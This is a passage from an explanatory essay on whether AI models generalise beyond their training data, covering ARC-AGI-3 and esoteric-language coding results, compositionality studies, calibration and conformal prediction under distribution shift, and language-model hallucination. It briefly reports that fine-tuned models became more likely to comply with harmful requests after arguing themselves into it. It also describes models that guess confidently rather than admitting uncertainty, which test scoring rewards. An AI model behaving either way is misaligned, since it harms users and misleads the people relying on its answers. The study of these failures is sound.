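For k = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.7%. If a more general learner needs twice as many bits to describe the same rule, the limit rises only to 1.4%, even though this learner can express vastly more rules. But the formula holds only for new cases from the training distribution.

Wider training data also can't cover future events. No text written in 2018 could have taught a model that a cough might be a symptom of Covid-19. Skill can't supply a fact that nobody recorded either, which is one reason some knowledge benchmarks penalise wrong answers. Skill should help most where a model can get the information it needs by experiment.

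### New games and a new proof

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

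By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a special test setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026).

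ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two test setups differed for an earlier version of the model. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Across the amounts of reasoning the testers allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

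An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which according to The Decoder discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing old context raised the score. The games were equally unfamiliar in both setups, so the gap probably has more to do with memory than with novelty. ARC Prize answered that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but anyone deciding whether to use a system should treat the score as a measure of the model and its setup together.

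These results strongly suggest that a network can do more than repeat what it has seen. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It kept short notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

These results are weaker evidence about situations outside the games. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A wrong move usually does little harm and reveals something about the rules, whereas a driverless car cannot safely learn about floods by driving into one. A game can also be new to a system that has trained on similar ones. ARC Prize published 25 of the games at launch, and developers could have built many more like them for training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but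 that doesn't show how much practice on similar games contributed.

Some of the skill can also come from the program around a model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model and no training on the test games. His agents tested hypotheses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules in files.

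OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. No training example can have contained the proof, although many will have contained the techniques. But mathematicians can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works, so a proof shows what a model can do at its best rather than how often it is wrong, which a hospital needs to know.

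### The objection that success follows the data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, thinks that their success still depends on how close a problem is to the training data. He demonstrated the basic problem in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), with small networks that learned to copy binary numbers. The training numbers were all even, so they all ended in 0. Given 1111, a network typically returned 1110. "Copy the input" and "copy the input but end with 0" fit the examples equally well, and the network had learned the second rule.

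Marcus and others expect large models to have the same weakness, but in places that are harder to notice because the training data cover so much more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, similarly concluded that the reasoning of frontier models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". If so, a rise from below 1% to 100% in eight months could mean that training had come to cover that kind of game. Outsiders can't rule this out from the scores alone, because they don't know what the models were trained on.

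### Programming in rare languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for tasks that developers have little reason to train on. They wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, and asked five models to solve them in five obscure languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The models received each language's documentation.

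The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 9 of the 80, and all the solved problems were from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let models edit files and run programs without limit, as programmers can, and submit up to three answers per problem. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The second column gives the number of public projects tagged with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a rough measure of how much training data exists. Python has 684,596 such projects.

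| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | Up to five tries with error reports | Full tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The early scores had therefore badly underestimated what the same model could do. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code for them. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. The models did best by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, as Marcus might expect. But nobody had told them to do so, and finding such a method is the kind of general skill that the wider-training view predicts.

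Rarity alone does not explain the scores. The ban on generators barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, although both have far fewer GitHub projects than Brainfuck. Brainfuck is hard to write directly because the programmer must keep track of every memory cell. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their study did not separate rarity from difficulty.

Weaker models gained much less from the tools. Averaged over the four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and an open model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%. The best and worst of the study's six agents were only 6.6 percentage points apart on a standard test of repairing Python software, so a buyer who compared them on that test would have had little warning of the difference. Written advice to use generators hardly helped the weaker agents. With a small library of working helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from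 solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

### Small models with known training data

Better evidence for Marcus's view comes from models small enough for researchers to control everything they learn. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer language model from scratch on invented facts. For example, a model might learn that Ann works for Acme and that Acme is based in Oslo. A two-hop question would be "Where is Ann's employer based?"

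The model learned every individual fact but practised combining only some of them. It later answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the practised group. With more training, it also improved on questions where only the first fact came from outside that group. When the second fact came from outside the group, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

The failure came from how the two steps were split across the model's layers. The lower layers identified the employer correctly. When a question needed only a single fact, they also found the answer, and the upper layers just passed it on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact themselves, and they had learned to do this only for facts practised in two-hop questions. Reusing the same layers for both steps largely solved the problem. The model had already learned the facts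 it needed, so adding more facts to the training data would not have fixed the failure.

A similar dispute about combining known parts goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks give no reason to expect it. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a small network that showed systematicity after training on many miniature languages. Given that "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" means three red discs and "kiki" means a disc of another colour, the network could infer that "kiki blicket" means three discs of that colour.

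Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined that network. All its training languages had four words for colours and three for operations, and no operation produced more than eight discs. The network had trouble with rules even slightly outside this range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. They add that systematic behaviour would not have been enough, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why a system that can handle one sentence must be able to handle a related one.

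A theoretical result by Yang and colleagues explains how a model with a perfect test score can still have such failures. They compare two ways of solving a problem in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its steps into one text, all of which it can read. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

Suppose that in every training problem the last step happens to be multiplication by 1. A chain-of-thought model can then get every answer right by copying the previous result. If that rule is shorter than the correct one, a learner biased toward short rules will learn it. Tests on similar problems won't reveal the mistake, but a problem that ends with multiplication by 3 will. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can be perfect on whole problems from its training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems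 alone. The recursive model can't take this kind of shortcut because it never receives the surrounding text.

The proof concerns an idealised learner, and it does not rule out benefits from wider training. A single training problem ending with multiplication by 3 would have ruled out the copying rule. Wider data therefore remove every shortcut they contradict, but not the others.

None of these three studies shows that frontier models fail in the same way. A frontier model can write down "Ann works for Acme" before it looks up Acme, which turns one two-hop question into two simple ones. The small models had to answer without writing out the intermediate step, and were trained on far less data.

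### When training on reasoning transfers

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models between the two extremes, mostly with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They trained the models further on solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Further training | Coding | Graduate-level science |
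|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| 20,480 checked solutions with full reasoning, eight passes | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning, eight passes | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Full reasoning from an arithmetic game | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning about mathematics improved the model's performance in both other subjects, and so did training on reasoning about a simple number game. This supports the idea that a model can learn procedures, such as checking and backtracking, that are useful beyond the subject it learned them in. Training on the lower-quality solutions made the model worse at both subjects.

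The length of training also mattered. Scores on other subjects often fell before recovering, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training did not transfer. With the total amount of training held fixed, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass over 20,480 examples gave 46.8%. The larger set was worse when the model had too little time to learn from it, but eight passes over it gave the best results.

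Smaller models gained little or got worse. They produced longer answers, which Ren and colleagues interpret as imitating the form of reasoning without its substance. Unwanted behaviour also spread in the models that improved, which became more likely to comply with harmful requests after generating arguments for doing so.

This transfer goes beyond the extra training but not beyond all training, since the models had very probably been trained on plenty of code and science before the study began. The mathematics may have helped them make better use of what they had already learned.

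### Tests that could separate the two views

The two views imply different results on equally difficult problems. If success depends on similarity to the training data, scores should fall as problems become less like the training examples, but if general skill is enough, scores should stay about the same. Most existing tests cannot show which view is right, because unfamiliar problems tend to be harder as well.

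Sharma and Chopra describe an experiment that would avoid the confusion. Researchers would invent small programming languages of matched complexity and train models on different amounts of each. Any difference in scores would come from the amount of training data. The method is practical for small and medium-sized models, but only the developers of frontier models could run it on frontier models.

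Testers can write problems after a model's training has ended. Sharma and Chopra plan a new private set of at least 40 problems every six months, with the first due in November 2026. Writing problems after training rules out memorised answers, but not practice on very similar problems, so testers also need to measure how different the problems are from the training data. GitHub counts are a crude measure. Kang and colleagues' method, which trains a classifier to distinguish test data from training data, would be better, but developers would have to provide access to the training data.

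The answer may differ between models. With full tools, GPT-5.4 did equally well on Whitespace and Shakespeare, while Haiku 4.5 scored 81.3% on Whitespace and 7.5% on Shakespeare. Testers should therefore plot a separate curve for each model and record its confidence and score at every distance, since a drop in accuracy is less dangerous when confidence drops too.

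## How confidence is estimated, and whether it holds under new conditions

How engineers estimate a system's confidence partly determines whether that confidence drops along with accuracy. They can adjust a trained network's probabilities, train several networks and see where their outputs differ, or measure how far an input lies from the training examples. They can also replace the single answer with a list that usually contains the right one. These methods use the numbers inside a system, not the confidence that a language model writes in its answer. Each method assumes something about how new cases relate to old ones, and that assumption can become false when conditions change.

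### Temperature scaling

Ordinary training pushes networks towards overconfidence. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, during further training on multiple-choice science questions. Between an early and a late stage of that training, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

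Temperature scaling corrects a network after training. Engineers run it on labelled examples that it was not trained on and divide all its raw scores by one constant T, called the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

They choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the right answer) on those examples. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence. For example, if the raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" are 4, 2 and 1, a T of 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 63%. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

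This works well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. Finding T took a fraction of a second. More elaborate corrections with thousands of constants did worse because they fitted the quirks of the held-out examples.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution. If they don't, the temperature T corrects for the wrong amount of overconfidence. Because T is a single constant, it also can't lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without lowering it on familiar ones.

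Even a perfect calibration score can hide this problem. Suppose a clinic's model assigns 90% confidence to its prediction for each of 100 patients. Ninety patients resemble its training examples, and its predictions are correct for 95% of them, or 85.5 on average. The other ten are unfamiliar, and its predictions are correct for 45% of them, or 4.5 on average. The total is 90 correct predictions out of 100, so the ECE is zero even though the model is overconfident about the unfamiliar patients.

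With the costs used earlier, 1 for an error and 0.2 for a doctor's review, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 80%. The model states 90% confidence, so it answers all 100 cases. Its errors on the ten unfamiliar patients cost 5.5, while having a doctor review those patients would have cost 2. If unfamiliar patients later make up half of the clinic's cases, accuracy drops to 70% while the model still states 90% confidence.

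### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble is a group of networks, often five or ten, that engineers train separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities. It can also measure how much those probabilities differ from one network to another to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The average alone would not be enough. If half the networks give a patient a 99% chance of having a disease and the other half give 1%, the average is 50%, just as it would be if every network had said 50%. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates the two cases. For two classes it ranges from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit for an even split. The disagreement is

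entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

When every network outputs 50%, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The networks agree, so the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. When half output 99% and half output 1%, the difference is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, and nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

Bayesian methods extend the idea from a few networks to every possible setting θ of a network's weights. Each setting counts in proportion to its probability given the training data D:

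p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can calculate this integral for a large network, so engineers approximate it. In variational inference, they replace each weight with a bell curve, learn its centre and width, and draw new weights from the curves for every prediction. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep one set of weights but repeat the prediction many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. The spread of the repeated predictions indicates uncertainty, as disagreement does in an ensemble.

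Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) say in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* that approximations of the uncertainty in a model's weights quickly become inaccurate and require too much computation as models grow. They instead put the uncertainty in the signals that pass between layers, so a system can sample those signals rather than the weights. They tested this on networks with 3 to 6 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Llama3-8B, so how useful it is for large models is still unknown.

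Disagreement between networks can serve as a warning only if networks that fit the training data equally well give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. They often do, but the five FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones all made the same wrong forecast for Hurricane Lee.

### Tests on corrupted images and new questions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large-scale comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. They then tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table shows the median ECE over these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions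 exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

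Every method's calibration got worse as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling did well when the corruption was mild, but good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to badly damaged ones. Ensembles held up best, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Their advantage did not come simply from size, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but the researchers found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

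Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories in each record. The median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it. The ensemble, at 0.100, was no better than the uncorrected network on ECE, though its Brier score was better.

Ovadia and colleagues also ran a test that resembled the problem of leaves and twigs in Dietterich's stream samples. They trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Ensembles did best again, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

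Xie and colleagues tried to prevent overconfidence during training instead of correcting it afterwards. They save a copy of the network from an early stage, when its calibration is best, and penalise the network for moving too far from that copy's predictions as training continues. They also use the early network's grouping of examples to set how confident later predictions should be. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained this way had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives at every level of corruption.

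Their tests on language models show that the effect of shift is easy to overestimate. After training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 6.5% on new questions from that set and 18.3% on a harder set, ARC-Challenge. When they trained the model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was still 17.2%, so most of the increase came from the difficulty of the questions.

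Shift had a clearer effect on models trained with the new method. Their ECE on ARC-Challenge was 3.6% after training on that set and 9.3% after training on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, a third set of science questions, the corresponding figures were 2.2% and 2.5%, so changing the question set does not always matter much. Including models trained on the target set made it possible to separate the error caused by shift from the error present without it, as Sun and colleagues' control group did in the cyclone experiment.

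### Disagreement far from the data

Corrupted images still show familiar objects, but on inputs far from the training data, ensembles have another weakness, which they inherit from the networks they combine. Hein and colleagues proved that a single ReLU network can become almost certain about sufficiently extreme inputs. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the argument to groups of networks and to a single input feature that grows without limit.

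As the feature grows, each network's class probabilities settle at fixed values, so every measure calculated from them settles too. Ulmer and Cinà proved this for the highest class probability, the variance between networks, the entropy of the average and the disagreement measure above. The result covers single networks, ensembles and dropout. Beyond a certain point, moving the input farther away barely changes the estimated uncertainty.

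The final level of uncertainty can be high or low. Suppose each of five networks ends up certain of one class. If all five choose class A, the ensemble's confidence is 100% and its disagreement is zero, however absurd the input. If three choose A and two choose B, the average for A is 60% and the disagreement stays at 0.97 bits. The ensemble therefore flags the input only if its members happen to extrapolate differently beyond the training data.

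In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments with synthetic two-dimensional data, an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were much less noticeable in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. The proof also requires every class score to keep changing as the feature grows. In one of their plots, about 6% of the points did not meet this condition. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for these methods but not success on particular inputs.

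### Distance-based detection

A distance-based detector checks whether an input resembles anything in the training set, without using the network's confidence. Engineers run each training example through the network and store the output of one of its last layers as a list of numbers. For a new input, the detector calculates the same kind of list and measures its distance to the nearest stored example or to the centre of the nearest class. If the distance is above a cutoff, the system abstains.

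Engineers usually choose the cutoff so that the detector accepts a fixed share of familiar inputs, such as 95%. They cannot set the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, because they have no examples of inputs they did not foresee. That share can be large with any kind of detection score. Xie and colleagues compared six ways of training an image classifier. With cutoffs that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the classifiers also accepted 56% to 81% of the images from other collections.

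Better detectors would help, but they can't remove all of the difficulty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a method that has seen only familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They proved that this is impossible in general when the two kinds overlap, because the same input could then be either. In some settings it is impossible even without overlap. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

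*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more precise conditions under which a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. It is not enough that these inputs don't overlap with familiar ones, because the two can still be arbitrarily close, and any finite set of examples then fits infinitely many boundaries between them.

A detector can identify unfamiliar inputs if a gap of known width τ separates them from familiar ones. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so the detector can accept those inputs and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many training examples they need. Garov and Chaudhuri proved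 similar results without a gap, when the probability of familiar or unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly across the space of inputs.

The number of examples needed can be enormous, though. If familiar inputs filled a 20-dimensional cube ten times as wide as the gap, covering it would take more than 10²¹ neighbourhoods of radius τ. This is one reason to measure distance in a network's compressed signals, where familiar inputs take up far less room. But compression can also close the gap, as in the earlier example of the cows and the empty meadow.

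### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. Engineers choose how often the list should contain the right answer, a rate called coverage, and under one assumption the method guarantees at least that rate.

Suppose a hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the model's training data. For each of them, engineers calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the right diagnosis was unlikely. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the position of the cutoff is

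(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the result is not a whole number, they round it up.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 55%, bronchitis 35% and asthma 10%, the list contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient is no different in kind from the other 99. If so, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 lowest. Whenever it is, the list includes the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. With too few calibration patients, the list includes every possible diagnosis. For example, a 95% target with nine patients would require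 the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist.

This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but a patient from a different hospital may not. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a 90% rate can again consist of 95% for familiar patients and 45% for unfamiliar ones. In addition, a list drawn from known diseases cannot include a new disease.

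If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, reweighting the calibration cases restores the guarantee. Ryan Tibshirani and three co-authors published the method in 2019. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common that kind of input has become. Suppose 80% of the hospital's usual patients are under 65, and the 99 calibration patients include 79 younger and 20 older ones. A new clinic has equal numbers of each. A younger patient now gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and an older one 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

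Engineers add up the weights in order of score, from lowest to highest, until they reach 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's own weight. If the highest scores all belong to older patients, the cutoff moves from the 90th smallest score to the 96th. The lists get longer because difficult patients are now more common.

Reweighting works only for covariate shift, because it assumes that the right answer for any given input has stayed the same. The ratio must also be known or well estimated, and the calibration set must cover every kind of input. If the hospital had never treated anyone over 65, p_old would be zero for those patients, and no weight could make up for the missing cases.

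### When the settings change

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Companies often store a language model's weights less precisely to save memory, and they may change the temperature used to calculate its probabilities. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested conformal prediction under such changes. They ran eight small language models at all 12 combinations of three precision levels and four temperatures.

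One experiment always ran the models with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, but calculated the cutoff under each combination of weight precision and temperature in turn. The table shows how often the list contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models, against a target of 90%.

| Task | Cutoff from the same settings | Cutoff from other settings, average | Cutoff from other settings, worst |
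|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A low temperature can do this damage because it makes the probabilities more extreme. Suppose there are two possible answers and the wrong one's raw score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the right answer has a probability of 27% and a conformal score of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 12% and its score is 0.88. With a cutoff of 0.75 calculated at the higher temperature, the system would keep the right answer on the list at that temperature but drop it at the lower one.

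The effect varied widely between models. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over the temperatures in use, the worst mismatched cutoff gave coverage of 89% for one model on DBpedia-14 and 22% for another. They could not predict which changes would do harm. Calculating a separate cutoff for every combination and using the largest restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases, but it made the lists longer and requires knowing the possible settings in advance.

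### Limited and unlimited shifts

A guarantee can therefore still hold after a change that engineers know about, such as a new mix of patients or a switch between tested settings. Knowing a rough limit on the change also helps. If at most 5% of future cases are of a new kind and the rest are like the calibration cases, a conformal method with a 90% target will still cover at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of all cases. Raising the target to 95% raises this minimum to just over 90%. The guarantee does not protect the new cases, because the system could miss the right answer in all of them.

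If conditions can change in any way, old data cannot guarantee anything useful about new cases. For example, a system that had correctly learned to be confident that a cough meant a cold would have stayed confident after COVID-19 spread in 2020, when that was no longer justified. It could have avoided the mistake by always listing every disease, but such a list would not help a doctor.

In practice, operators can keep collecting the correct answers for a sample of recent cases while the system is in use, compare its accuracy with its stated confidence, and refit the temperature or the conformal cutoff when the two differ. Of 100 cases at 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, with a standard deviation of 3. If 30% of the clinic's patients were unfamiliar, only about 80 answers would be right, well outside the normal variation. With 10% unfamiliar patients, the count would still be 90,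 as in the earlier example, so operators should also check unusual cases separately. Even an imperfect detector can help find them.

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a way for conformal prediction to adjust automatically. The system starts with an allowed error rate, such as 10%, and changes it after every case. If the system's list of possible answers misses the right one, it lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later lists longer. If the list contains the right answer, it raises the rate by 0.1 points. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so the rate settles when 90% of the lists contain the right answer.

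With these step sizes, the share of misses after n cases differs from 10% by at most 91/n, or less than one percentage point after 10,000 cases. This holds for any sequence of cases, however the conditions change. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and the system must receive the right answer soon after each prediction. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Weather forecasters find out within days, but the first cyclone of an unfamiliar strength may reach land before the system has made any correction.

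## Whether language models know when they do not know

Unlike a classifier, which has to choose one of its classes even when the input fits none of them, a language model can write "I don't know". Instead, it often makes up a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In May 2025, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

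*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reported this test and traced such guesses to two causes. The first stage of training makes some errors statistically likely, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revised the argument and added new experiments.

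### Errors from error-free text

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce false statements even if everything in the collection is true. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the easier task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible false statements, one can count a statement as true when its probability is above 1/E. The test material is half true statements from the training text and half random false ones. The proof shows that

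share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining normally keeps small.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date's probability falls just below that, so the model rejects them all. The true date makes up half of the test material, so the model misclassifies half of it. With δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picked a date at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time.

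Language models make few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get them from the text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model lacks using Alan Turing's idea that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times.

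The birthday result assumes random, independent facts, and it doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

The proof also applies only to a model that imitates its training text well. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would imitate that text poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. It adds that abstaining may be easier for a model that knows less. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little must determine which questions it can answer.

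### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further and use test scores to choose between versions. Most tests count only right answers. Guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

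Accuracy alone can make a model that abstains look less knowledgeable than one that guesses, as happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When each question came with a note that only right answers would count and an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had trailed because of its abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

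The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile above a chosen threshold t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) = t, which gives

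L = t / (1 − t)

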